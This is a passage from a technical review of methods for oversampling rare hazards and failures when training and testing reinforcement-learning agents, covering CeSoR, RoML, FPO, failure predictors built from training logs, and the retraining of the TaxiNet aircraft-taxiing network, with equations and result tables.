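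$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times \frac{5}{20} = 0.4$$

of its true frequency. The reference samples prevent this share from ever falling below 0.2. A hazard that the proposal has made 20 times too common has the opposite error. Its weight should be 0.05 but rises to 0.2, and it counts for $0.2 + 0.8 \times 20 \times 0.2 = 3.4$ times its true frequency. With clipping, then, a stale proposal does change what the policy trains for. It exaggerates the old hazard and understates the new one.

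Clipping is probably common in the driving game, because the weight of a drive is a product over 20 actions. If the proposal raised emergency brakes from 0.2% to 2% and reduced the other actions in proportion, a drive with one emergency brake would have a weight of about 0.14, and a drive with two about 0.014. Clipping would raise both weights to 0.2.

This may also help to explain a puzzle in the maze. Greenberg and colleagues argue that the sampler keeps the agent risk-averse while the soft-risk schedule still uses most episodes. But exact weights would cancel the effect of the extra guards on average, so in the first rounds the agent would train for its ordinary mean return whatever the sampler did. Clipping prevents the weights from fully cancelling that effect. If a proposal puts a guard in 80% of episodes, with an average penalty of 64 points, exact weights still give an average penalty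 of 6.4 points for crossing the guarded zone. With CeSoR's clipping and reference share, the average is about 10.4, which makes the short path look worse than it is. Other effects, such as less noisy gradients from guarded episodes, could also contribute, and the experiments with one component at a time don't separate them.

A different formula would avoid the need for an upper limit. If the trainer treats the whole batch as one sample from the mixture of both distributions, each episode gets the weight

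$$w(c) = \frac{p(c)}{0.2\,p(c) + 0.8\,q(c)}$$

which can never exceed 5, and the weighted average remains exact. CeSoR weights the two groups separately instead.

### From single episodes to whole tasks

A year later, Greenberg and colleagues applied the same sampler to meta-learning, where an agent learns to adapt quickly to tasks it hasn't seen. They called the method RoML, for robust meta reinforcement learning. In one example, a simulated cheetah has to run with an unknown body mass and can use its first episode to work out how to move. The context is now the whole task, and CVaR is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks.

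The change lets RoML use any baseline without biasing the gradient. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the return, often a learned prediction of it, to make the gradient less noisy. In ordinary CVaR training, any baseline except the cut-off itself biases the gradient, because a policy update changes the probabilities of the episodes in the tail. In RoML, the tail is made up of tasks, whose probabilities are fixed. The set of worst tasks still changes as the agent learns, but the tasks that cross its edge all have an expected return equal to the cut-off, and as much probability enters the set as leaves it, so the exchange adds nothing to the gradient. The proof assumes that returns are continuous and that similar tasks have similar values.

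So the moving tail doesn't bias the gradient here, but the sampler still has to find it. RoML finds it much as CeSoR does, except that it estimates the cut-off from all the sampled tasks, using their importance weights, and not just from the reference samples. It can therefore run without reference samples.

RoML also updates the policy differently from CeSoR, which makes a stale proposal more dangerous. CeSoR weights the episodes in its policy step, while RoML passes all the sampled tasks to the learning algorithm unweighted and uses weights only for the sampler. The agent therefore trains for the mean return on whatever tasks the sampler provides. This is the right objective when the proposal matches the worst tasks, and no data is wasted. But a stale proposal gives the agent the wrong objective even without clipping, and the convergence argument for CeSoR's policy doesn't apply.

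RoML still performed well in experiments despite this risk. Greenberg and colleagues added it to two existing meta-learning algorithms, VariBAD and PEARL, and trained simulated cheetahs, humanoids and ants on tasks that varied in target speed or position, mass or other physical properties. The objective was CVaR, the mean over the worst 5% of tasks. RoML had a higher average CVaR than the algorithm it was built on in all 18 comparisons, with the same settings and 30 training runs each.

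The size of the gain varied a lot. On the cheetah with varying mass, RoML raised VariBAD's CVaR from 1,072 to 1,259. In one comparison with PEARL, on a cheetah with ten varying properties, CVaR went from 1,140 to 1,141, well within the variation between runs. The mean return over all tasks improved in 5 of the 18 comparisons, so in most cases the better results on hard tasks came with somewhat worse results on other tasks.

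A simpler method that trained only on the worst 5% of each ordinary batch failed to learn in any of the cheetah environments, even with many more steps. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that its effective batches were too small. Oversampling hard tasks avoids this problem because every task the agent attempts contributes to the update.

They also tested RoML on a maze in which the short path crosses a bridge and rain makes the bridge slippery. The sampler controlled the distribution of rain intensity. As with the guards, it affected training mainly in the first half, and once the agent had learned to take the long path, the proposal gradually went back to the original distribution. This run had no reference samples, so the drift back doesn't depend on them, which fits the explanation from the weights. The run doesn't show that a sampler can do without them, because the proposal for the rain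 was always an exponential distribution, which gives some probability to every intensity and so can't exclude a separate hazard.

The RoML experiments use a reference share of zero for the bridge and 20% for the cheetahs, humanoids and ants. But these are different problems, and Greenberg and colleagues did not test several shares on the same one. The main CeSoR experiments use 20% as standard and don't compare shares either. The finding that reference samples stabilise the cut-off is useful, but a trainer can't tell from it whether 5% would be enough or whether a rare hazard needs 50%.

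In a more direct test of staleness, Greenberg and colleagues replaced RoML's sampler with one that never updates. It drew 100 tasks from the original distribution at the start of training, kept the five with the lowest returns, and then chose among them at random for the rest of training. The table gives the mean return over the worst 5% of test tasks, plus or minus one standard deviation across runs.

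| Cheetah environment | No special sampling (VariBAD) | Sampler fixed at the start | RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three varying properties | 835 ± 30 | 839 ± 20 | 935 ± 17 |
| Ten properties, set a | 1,126 ± 6 | 1,056 ± 34 | 1,227 ± 13 |
| Ten properties, set b | 1,536 ± 39 | 1,340 ± 57 | 1,697 ± 24 |
| Ten properties, set c | 988 ± 13 | 978 ± 12 | 999 ± 20 |

The agent did clearly worse with the fixed sampler than with no special sampling on two of the four environments, and about the same on the other two. RoML did best on all four, though only by a small margin on the last.

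The fixed sampler had other handicaps besides being out of date. It trained the agent on only five tasks, which may be too few to learn from even if they are the right ones. It also chose them when the agent could barely move, and Greenberg and colleagues observe that in some environments the hard tasks stand out only after the agent has learned a basic policy. So the five tasks may never have been especially hard. Fitting a full distribution halfway through training and then freezing it would have shown the effect of a stale proposal more clearly.

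## Predicting the best hazard distribution from the current policy

CeSoR and RoML choose the next proposal from the failures in the last batch. A sampler could instead use a description of the current policy to predict which proposal would help that policy most. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) built such a sampler in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier method, OFFER (off-environment reinforcement learning), adjusts its proposal a little after every episode.

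### OFFER and the noise in the gradient

In OFFER, which Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, described, each episode leads to one step on the policy and one on the proposal. The policy step uses importance weights, so the agent still trains for its mean return under the original distribution. The proposal step tries to make the policy's gradient estimate less noisy. If the contexts are separate cases, the least noisy proposal is

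$$q^*_\theta(c) \propto p(c)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g_\theta(c)\rVert^2\right]}$$

where $g_\theta(c)$ is the gradient from one episode in context $c$. This target also moves as the policy changes.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. In 1% of episodes, they shifted the landscape to the right and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. An agent trained on the original distribution improved in ordinary episodes, but its overall result hardly changed because the rare episodes dominated it. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% when the policy had separate features for the two kinds of episode, and to about 90% when it had no features to distinguish them. The formula gives a similar ideal share of $10/(10 + 0.99)$, or 91%, if gradients are 1,000 times larger in rare episodes.

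In a harder version, the rare event happened only if two triggers occurred together. OFFER made both triggers more common. Its settings for slippery and jittery conditions, which mattered less, varied from run to run.

As in the theory behind CeSoR, OFFER's policy still converges with a stale proposal, provided that the proposal has full coverage and that conditions hold on the learning rate and on the shape of the objective near the optimum. But Ciosek and Whiteson don't have to assume a slowly changing policy to show that the proposal also converges, because the sampler's target stops changing once the policy has converged. Their guarantee concerns the end of training, so it provides little information about how well the proposal tracks its target before then.

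Paul and colleagues had two main objections to OFFER. The first was that the proposal that makes the gradient least noisy may not be the one the agent learns most from. The second was that OFFER needs a full model of the environment's transitions to calculate its weights, and those weights can become unstable if the context affects more than the starting state.

### From thousands of parameters to a fingerprint

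Fingerprint Policy Optimisation (FPO) more directly targets the proposal that would give the best policy after one more update. That proposal depends on the current policy, so the sampler needs the policy as an input. This is hard when the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters, because FPO's search method has rarely worked with more than about twenty inputs.

Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues designed an earlier method, ALOQ, for rare events that matter a great deal (*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, 2016). ALOQ models the return as a function of the context and all the policy's parameters, so it suits only very small policies.

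FPO replaces the parameters with a fingerprint, a short summary of what the policy does. The state fingerprint is a Gaussian distribution fitted to the states that the agent visits, and the action fingerprint is a Gaussian fitted to its actions. For a walking robot, the state fingerprint would record typical joint positions and speeds, and the action fingerprint would record typical motor commands. Each fingerprint also includes the training round number.

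These summaries are crude. For example, a single Gaussian represents a robot that sometimes turns left and sometimes right as going roughly straight. In their conference slides, Paul and colleagues describe the aim as "disambiguation, not accurate representation". The sampler only has to distinguish policies well enough to reuse what it learned from similar ones. Identifying a policy by its round number alone was not enough, because the model then treated all differences in return as noise.

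### Choosing the next proposal

FPO records every proposal it has tried, along with the policy's fingerprint at the time and the resulting policy's return. It fits a Gaussian process to these records. This statistical model predicts a function's value at a new input from its values at earlier inputs, and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Using such a model to choose the next input is called Bayesian optimisation, and it is useful when each trial takes a lot of time or computation.

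One round of training goes like this:

1. Keep the current fingerprint fixed and search for the proposal with the best score under the Gaussian process.
2. Draw contexts from that proposal and run the policy in them.
3. Update the policy on these episodes, without importance weights.
4. Run the new policy in fresh episodes, estimate its mean return under the original distribution and take its fingerprint.
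5. Add the result to the records and refit the Gaussian process.

In the simpler of the two scoring rules that Paul and colleagues tested, the upper confidence bound, the score of a proposal with parameters $\phi$ is

$$\mu(\phi) + 2\sigma(\phi)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted return after the update and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty. A proposal can therefore win because it looks good or because the sampler has little experience with it. The other rule, FITBO, picks the proposal that should reveal most about the best achievable return.

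Without importance weights, the agent trains for the wrong mix of contexts, as in RoML. FPO relies on step 4 to limit the harm this does. If too many hazards make the agent overcautious, its return under the original distribution falls, and the sampler learns to avoid that proposal for similar policies.

Step 4 also accounts for rare hazards. When there are few possible contexts, FPO runs the new policy in all of them and weights each return by the context's original probability. For a continuous context, it uses numerical integration over selected values. A hazard with a probability of 2% would appear in only 1.6 of CeSoR's 80 reference samples on average, but FPO checks it after every update. This requires extra episodes in every round, and their number grows quickly if the context has many dimensions.

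### Three tasks with significant rare events

Paul and colleagues tested FPO on one simple task and two simulated robots, with ten training runs per method. In the simple task, cliff walker, the agent earns more the further it walks but loses 5,000 points if it goes over an edge whose position varies. In the second task, a two-legged "half cheetah" should normally run at a speed of 2, but in 2% of episodes the target is 4 and comes with a large bonus. This rare event is an opportunity rather than a hazard, but it poses the same sampling problem. In the third, a four-legged "ant" earns more for running faster, but speeds above 2 carry a 5% chance of damage, which brings a large penalty and ends the episode.

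The table gives the median return of the final policies under the original distribution. Both FPO rows use the upper confidence bound.

| Method | Cliff walker | Half cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO, state fingerprint | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |
| FPO, action fingerprint | 433 | 5,232 | 519 |
| Random proposal in every round | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Every context in every round, correctly weighted | – | 2,796 | 273 |
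| EPOpt | 282 | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| ALOQ | 57 | – | – |
| OFFER | – | 1,097 | – |
| Original distribution | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |

EPOpt draws episodes from the original distribution and updates the policy only on the worst ones in each batch. On the cheetah task, where the rare event is a bonus, it uses the best ones instead. EPOpt optimizes CVaR rather than the mean, so the comparison with FPO isn't quite fair to it. On the cheetah task, it needed about five times as many samples as FPO.

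OFFER did no better on the cheetah than ordinary sampling. Both produced agents that ran at the usual target speed of 2 and ignored the bonus. More surprisingly, the method that covered every context reached only about half of FPO's return, even though it had correct weights and never missed the rare event. FPO's biased training may have helped its agents, because practising the bonus far more often than it really occurs could break a cheetah's habit of running at the usual speed.

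The scoring rule mattered on the cheetah, where FITBO's medians were 3,187 with the state fingerprint and 4,091 with the action fingerprint. Paul and colleagues suspect that FITBO explored too much. On the ant, FITBO with the state fingerprint had the highest median, 704, but the differences between the versions of FPO weren't significant.

### How much did the chosen distribution change?

Paul and colleagues plotted the proposals that FPO chose during training. In the cliff walker, the proposals put the edge closer to the start than the original distribution does, so the agent got more practice with the dangerous positions. On the cheetah, FPO first gave the rare target a probability of about 0.5, then raised it to around 0.6 once the agent could reliably run at speeds above 2. On the ant, the probability of damage stayed around 0.5.

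The ant's failure region moves because the hazard appears only when the agent improves, since a slow ant can't get damaged. The agents trained on the original distribution improved for about 750 rounds, then learned to run faster than 2 and did much worse. The same happened with EPOpt. Yet the best proposal apparently hardly had to move, because a damage rate of 0.5 does nothing to an ant that is still slow, and the ant learns to hold back as soon as it speeds up.

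Paul and colleagues therefore tried fixed damage probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. All of them eventually matched FPO, but they learned much more slowly at first. The random proposals, which average 0.5, also eventually caught up. Paul and colleagues conclude that taking the current policy into account speeds up learning. That may be right, but FPO's own choices stayed close to 0.5, and learning with a fixed value of 0.5 was still slow at first. Individual runs may have varied more than the plotted curve.

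The cheetah results are stronger evidence for active selection, since FPO's median was more than twice that of random proposals. But random proposals also vary widely from round to round, and Paul and colleagues ran the fixed schedules only on the ant. A constant probability of 0.6 might have done as well on the cheetah. So the experiments support FPO as a way to find a useful level of oversampling without much prior knowledge, but they provide less evidence about whether it can follow a failure region that moves a long way.

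### Where the prediction runs out

Refitting to recent failures requires little more than the failures and their weights, while prediction requires a fingerprint that distinguishes policies suited to different proposals, regular tests across the whole range of contexts, and records from policies similar to the current one. The advantage of prediction is that the sampler can reuse old experience. If an agent loses its ability to brake and starts to behave as it did earlier in training, a predictor could return to the proposal that helped then, without waiting for enough crashes to refit.

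FPO's Gaussian process would allow this only in part. It measures how relevant an old record is by multiplying the similarities between the proposals, between the round numbers and between the fingerprints. An old record therefore loses influence as training goes on, even if the agent goes back to exactly the same behaviour. The rate of loss depends on a length scale, the distance over which the model treats returns as similar.

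By the same formula, the predictions distinguish less between proposals as the policy moves away from past fingerprints. The similarity to a fingerprint at distance $d$, measured in length scales, is $e^{-d^2/2}$, which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.011 at 3. If every past fingerprint is three length scales away, the predicted differences between proposals shrink to about 1% of what they would be for a familiar policy. All proposals then score nearly the same, so the sampler chooses almost at random.

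This failure is fairly safe, since the uncertainty rises and the next few rounds supply new records. Policies also usually change gradually. FPO's policy updates limit how far the action probabilities can move, so the previous round normally provides a close neighbour. The failure is more likely after a sudden switch in behaviour, such as a change of route. Paul and colleagues did not test such a switch.

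A misleading fingerprint could do more harm. Two cars may have almost the same average speed and steering, while one brakes half a second too late in fog. The Gaussian process would then predict the same best hazard distribution for both, and its uncertainty would not rise to reflect the mistake.

FPO also evaluates a proposal only by the return after the next policy update. If a proposal prepares the agent for a later hazard but doesn't raise that return, FPO doesn't favor it. Paul and colleagues left longer horizons to future work.

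### Successors from 2025 and 2026

A newer group of methods predicts how badly the agent will do in each context, without a separate fingerprint. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model on the contexts of past batches and the agent's losses in them. The model then scores a large pool of candidate contexts, and the agent trains on those with the highest predicted losses, without having to run on the rest.

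The method depends on the order of difficulty staying the same from one update to the next. Wang and colleagues show that this is likely if the update is small, and *Fast and Robust* (2025), a follow-up, relies on the same idea. But in the two-hazard example, training reversed the order of A and B. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, call such a reversal rank-flipping. They point out that the model learns losses under the current policy, and the trainer then uses them to choose practice for the next one. Under smoothness assumptions, the average prediction error is at most

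$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}} + L\eta G$$

The first term covers the limits of the model and its data. In the second, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the policy's parameters, and $G$ is the largest possible gradient. More data can reduce the first term but not the second. This is an upper limit, so the real error from the delay may be much smaller.

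One remedy is to train a model to predict losses one step ahead. It learns from pairs of consecutive batches, with the earlier batch as input and the losses in the later one as the target. In use, it takes the latest batch and predicts the losses after the next policy update. The recent losses serve as a fingerprint of the current policy. If the model captures the direction of change, the error from the delay shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

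Wen and colleagues compared the look-ahead predictor with the original on five simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. The look-ahead version had the better mean return over the worst 10% of contexts on all five. The gain was largest for a walking robot, from −27.9 ± 19.1 to −1.5 ± 7.2, but on the half cheetah it was only from −184.0 ± 8.3 to −180.2 ± 6.4, which is within the error. On one task, a lunar lander, they also gave the original predictor the same three batches of history, and it still did worse, which suggests that the look-ahead itself helps, not just the extra data.

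On four of the five tasks, the look-ahead version also beat a method that measures the losses of candidate tasks directly, and it narrowly lost on the fifth. So prediction can compete with direct measurement, at least when hard contexts are common. None of these tasks involved a hazard as rare as those in mountain car or the half cheetah.

*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) presents SHED, a method that explicitly summarizes an agent's policy by its scores in 10 to 15 fixed test environments. A second learner, the teacher, uses these scores to choose the next training environment. The teacher's reward is the agent's total improvement across the tests minus a penalty for uneven progress, so forgetting on any test lowers the reward.

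SHED also addresses two weaknesses of FPO. Its teacher plans for the agent's whole training instead of a single update, and it learns from 50 agents in succession, each trained from scratch in 50 environments. A new agent is therefore likely to pass through stages that the teacher has seen before. In a lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a maze, agents trained with SHED did better in unseen environments than agents trained with random environments or with two established methods for generating environments. On the lunar lander, performance dropped midway through training with the other methods but stayed stable with SHED.

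The fixed set of tests is the weak point when hazards are rare. If a hazard occurs in 1% of environments and the trainer draws 15 tests at random, there is an 86% chance that none of them contains it, and the teacher would then get no data on the agent's failures there. Li and colleagues spread their tests over the range of each setting, and argue that a finite set is enough if small changes to an environment change the agent's score only slightly. The cliff walker breaks that condition, because a small shift of the edge can turn a good walk into a loss of 5,000 points.

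## Using an agent's earlier failures to find its later ones

The samplers described so far learn from an agent that still does badly often enough to provide data, which a well-trained agent may not. Uesato and colleagues tested simulated humanoids that had trained for just under 300,000 episodes, and the median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, collecting 100 falls to fit a proposal would take about 11 million episodes. But the same agent fell far more often while it was learning, and the training log records the contexts in which it fell. A proposal fitted to those earlier falls can help find later ones if the finished agent still fails in similar contexts, but it will be out of date if training has moved the failure region.

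### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the log to predict failures. Each training example consists of a context, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed. If the agent added random noise to its actions to explore, the example also includes the amount of noise. They dropped the early episodes, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 for a driving task and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

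The reasoning is easiest to follow if the failure probability splits into two factors:

$$f_\theta(c) = g(c)\,h(\theta)$$

Here $g(c)$ is the difficulty of the context and $h(\theta)$ is the weakness of the agent. Suppose an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one. The same number of episodes then contains 1,000 times as many failures, all of which help the network learn $g$. The final agent fails so rarely that its $h$ is hard to learn, but this matters little because the search only has to rank the contexts, and $h$ cancels when the tester turns the predictions into a proposal.

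Such a split is the special case in which an old proposal stays ideal, and Uesato and colleagues don't claim that real agents fit it. Because the network receives the stage of training as an input, it can also learn that some contexts become safe sooner than others, if the log contains enough failures.

To find a single failure, the tester draws a large set of contexts from the original distribution and runs the agent only in the one with the highest predicted failure probability. If the agent succeeds, the tester draws a new set. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester uses the square-root rule from the two-hazard example, with the predicted failure probabilities $f(c)$:

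$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\sqrt{f(c)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_c p(c)\sqrt{f(c)}$$

To sample from this distribution, the tester draws a context from the original distribution, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(c)}$, and runs the agent only if the context is kept. Each failure gets an importance weight of $Z/\sqrt{f(c)}$. Estimating $Z$ requires evaluating $f$ on many contexts, but it doesn't require running the agent.

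### Driving and humanoid results

In the driving task, the context is the shape of the track, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, the context is the starting pose, and the agent fails if it falls. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each figure is the median over five agents, with the range in brackets. Replaying means running the agent again in the contexts where it failed during training, starting with the most recent.

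| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying old failures | no failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the median agent, the predictor made the search for failures 198 times as efficient in driving and 3,100 times as efficient on the humanoid. The driving search went from 2.7 hours to about one minute, plus 5 minutes to train the predictor. The humanoid search went from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training.

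Replaying the failures of weaker agents was about 11 times as efficient as random testing on the median humanoid, so some of the old contexts still caused failures. But one humanoid no longer failed in any of the recorded contexts. The driving agents had trained on a harder set of tracks. Fewer than 20 of these could occur in the original distribution, and the agents no longer failed on any of those. The predictor still worked in all of these cases, apparently because the agents had learned to handle particular contexts while staying weak in similar ones.

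The predictor's ranking also remained useful among its top-ranked candidates. In the main experiments, the tester chose from 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses. With sets ten times as large, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell further, to 3 in driving and 11 on the humanoid.

A search this fast may still find only one kind of failure. Estimating the failure rate is a harder test, because the proposal has to cover all the important kinds. Uesato and colleagues counted the episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. In driving, this took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. On the humanoid, it took 15,000 with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing. They argue that the proposal must therefore have had good coverage, since a badly undersampled group of failures would have had enormous weights and made the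 estimates erratic. This argument is convincing for large groups of failures, but the proposal could miss a group that accounts for a tenth of all failures and the estimate could still be within a factor of three.

They did not train agents on the failures the search found. The closest they came was to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In random tests, 36 of the 50 never failed, so those tests could not rank the 36. Choosing by the predictor's estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so an earlier agent isn't always less reliable. The humanoid searches in the table used versions selected in this way, so the log may have included failures of later versions as well as earlier ones.

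### If earlier failures are a poor guide

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in contexts related to those in which the final agent fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Their evidence for the assumption is that the search and the estimates worked on two tasks with data from each agent's own training run.

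If the assumption is false, the search runs the agent in contexts it has already mastered. The search can then be slower than random testing, because it may keep missing the real failure region. A tester would notice that the search was finding nothing, but would find it harder to notice a bad estimate of the failure rate.

The two-hazard example shows why. After training, its agent crashes on hazard A with probability 0.01 and on B with probability 0.1, for a true crash rate of 0.11%. Suppose the weaker agents crashed constantly on A and almost never on B, so the predictor gives A a failure probability of 0.9 and B one of 0.0001. The proposal then draws B in only about 1% of runs. A test of 750 runs produces about seven crashes on A but has a 46% chance of producing none on B. When that happens, the estimate is about 0.01%, an eleventh of the true rate, and the seven crashes make the test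 look reliable. The estimate is still correct on average over many tests, because a single crash on B adds 0.13 percentage points to it, more than the entire true rate.

Uesato and colleagues offer several reasons to worry less about this. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the danger. The humanoid predictor gives a failure probability of about one half to any context unlike those in its records, so the tester will run unfamiliar contexts often. Finally, a tester can run random tests in parallel and use the random result if it includes several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But this last safeguard does little to make a short test more accurate, because 750 random episodes in the example would contain less than one crash on average.

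In a recent study of language models, the weaker version sometimes failed differently. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a fine-tuned model still produces a rare fault, such as an insecure way of comparing two passwords. The researchers created more failure-prone versions by reversing the change that fine-tuning had made to the model's output probabilities, and amplifying the reversal until failures were common. One way to use these failures, reweighting them much as in the driving and humanoid tests, worked well for short expressions with a single kind of failure. Longer pieces of code had several kinds of failure, the failure-prone version did not always produce them all, and the reweighted estimates were sometimes far off.

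Their alternative measures how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the strength of the reversal, then extrapolates to the fine-tuned model. This avoided the large misses, though it assumes the trend continues. Overall, 37 of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

### How much of an old log still holds

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) extends the use of the predictor with a search tool called Indago. Indago changes a context step by step to raise the predicted failure probability, rather than choosing the best of many random contexts, and it can start from an old failure. In tests on parking, humanoid and driving agents, it found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues.

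They also varied how much of the early log to discard, since an untrained agent acts at random and fails almost regardless of the context. The best predictor for parking ignored the first 50% of the log, but the best one for the humanoid ignored only the first 10%. None of the predictors was very accurate. In held-out parts of the parking and driving logs, only about a quarter of the contexts they marked as failures were real failures. Such a predictor can still help a search, because it only has to indicate which changes make failure more likely.

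The behavior recorded in a log can also differ from the final agent's. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took logs for the same three kinds of task and reran the final agents in the recorded contexts.

| Task | Contexts run again | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Failure rate in log | Failure rate of final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
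| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

Only 2% to 10% of all outcomes changed, but the share was much higher among the recorded failures, which made up a small minority of outcomes. About 60% of the failures in parking and on the humanoid did not recur, and nearly 40% of those in driving did not. Some of this is chance, since the outcome can vary between runs in the same context and Xu and colleagues ran each context only once. Chance may explain a lot of the change on the humanoid, where almost as many outcomes changed in one direction as in the other.

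Predictors trained on these partly outdated logs still worked on the final agents. As in the replay experiments, the overall pattern of failures stayed accurate longer than the individual records did. Xu and colleagues scored the predictors by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. A simple network that saw only the context scored 0.074, 0.153 and 0.213 on the logged outcomes of the three tasks, and 0.061, 0.149 and 0.235 on the final agents' outcomes. The scores on the final agents are roughly two to four times a random ranking's. *DreamTest*, which uses a learned model to simulate each episode step by step, did better than the simple network on all three tasks.

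Starting a search from old failures can also limit the variety of what it finds, even when it still finds many failures. In driving, a search that started from recorded failures and used *DreamTest*'s predictions produced about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 were exact repeats. Ranking a fresh set of contexts with the same predictions found about 12 new failures, while random testing found fewer than one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied set of failures would help with retraining, but they did not test this.

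### Reusing a search on the next version

Engineers who test one version of a system after another can reuse the search as well as the records. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, worked on searches that choose disturbances step by step, such as the movements of a pedestrian while a car approaches. The search is itself a reinforcement learner, with a reward for making the system fail. It learns a function $\hat Q(s)$ that gives the value of each possible disturbance in situation $s$. For a new version of the system, Corso and Kochenderfer combined the functions from $k$ earlier searches with a new one:

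$$\hat Q(s) = w_0(s)\,\hat Q_{\text{new}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,\hat Q_i(s)$$

The search learns the weights together with the new function. The weights sum to one and depend on the situation, so an old search can keep its influence where the system still fails as before and lose it elsewhere. The new function lets the search find failures that no earlier search found, a little like reference samples in a proposal.

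Reusing earlier failures was tested on two systems that improved over ten versions: an agent that learned to reach a goal on a grid without being caught, and a car whose blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees. For some versions of the grid agent, reuse halved the number of training steps needed to match a search from scratch. For some versions of the car, it cut that number by more than a factor of ten. But the car is a favorable case, because its blind spot always pointed in the same direction and only got narrower, so most of the later failures were probably already among the earlier ones. The grid agent actually learned between versions, and reuse helped less there.

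Reuse worked less well between systems that were about equally good but behaved differently. On grids with different layouts, the basic method needed more steps than a search from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed this by adding a learned linear transformation before and after each old function, so that the search could adapt a solution from a different layout, such as a mirror image. This cut the steps by up to 50%. A simpler approach, which retrained only the last layer of the previous search network, started well but ended up worse than a search from scratch in three of the four settings.

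These comparisons don't count the work done in the earlier searches, which is fair if engineers have to test every version anyway. But none of the systems changed in response to the failures those searches found, so the experiments don't show how useful old searches are after a targeted repair.

### Retraining an aircraft-taxiing network

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested and repaired TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centerline of a runway. Its neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, and a handwritten controller does the steering. The network learned through supervised learning on labelled images rather than by trial and error, but its failure region can still move when engineers retrain it.

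Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, to vary the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day in a flight simulator. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 meters of the runway centerline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in 55% of about 4,000 runs, and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

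The network had three main problems. It did badly in the dim light of early morning. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow caused errors, and turning off shadows in the simulator confirmed this. The network also failed about 1,450 meters along the runway, where another runway crossed it, because the markings there were obscured.

Fremont and colleagues first retrained the network without targeting any of these failures. They replaced the training images with the same number of new ones, drawn from the whole range of test conditions. The share of successful runs rose to 82%, and performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds. A network trained on more evenly spread images reached 83% and left the runway in only 0.6% of runs. But the failures at the runway intersection remained. A proposal fitted to the original network's failures would still have drawn many of its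 samples from early mornings and clear afternoons, where the problem was gone.

Next, they trained a network on images that overrepresented the intersection and the start of the runway, where performance was also weak. This raised the share of successful runs to 86%. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several meters from the centerline. Performance on the rest of the runway was worse than with either of the broadly retrained networks. The reason may be a shortage of images rather than forgetting in the usual sense. The training set had stayed the same size, so more images of the intersection meant fewer of everything else, and Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger set might be necessary.

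Targeted data had a clearer benefit for the indoor navigation system in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025). Adding 40,000 training samples from places where the system tended to fail, such as near featureless walls and thin objects, reduced its failure rate from 46% to 18%. Adding the same number of uniformly collected samples reduced it only to 34%.

Fremont and colleagues also tried adding failure cases to TaxiNet's existing training set, but this did no better than generating a larger set from scratch, even though they could find the remaining failures. They ran a cross-entropy sampler on the first retrained network, starting from the broad test distribution instead of the old failures. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler assigned 79% of its probability to positions between 1,400 and 1,600 meters along the runway, around the intersection.

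## Training an agent and an adversary in turn

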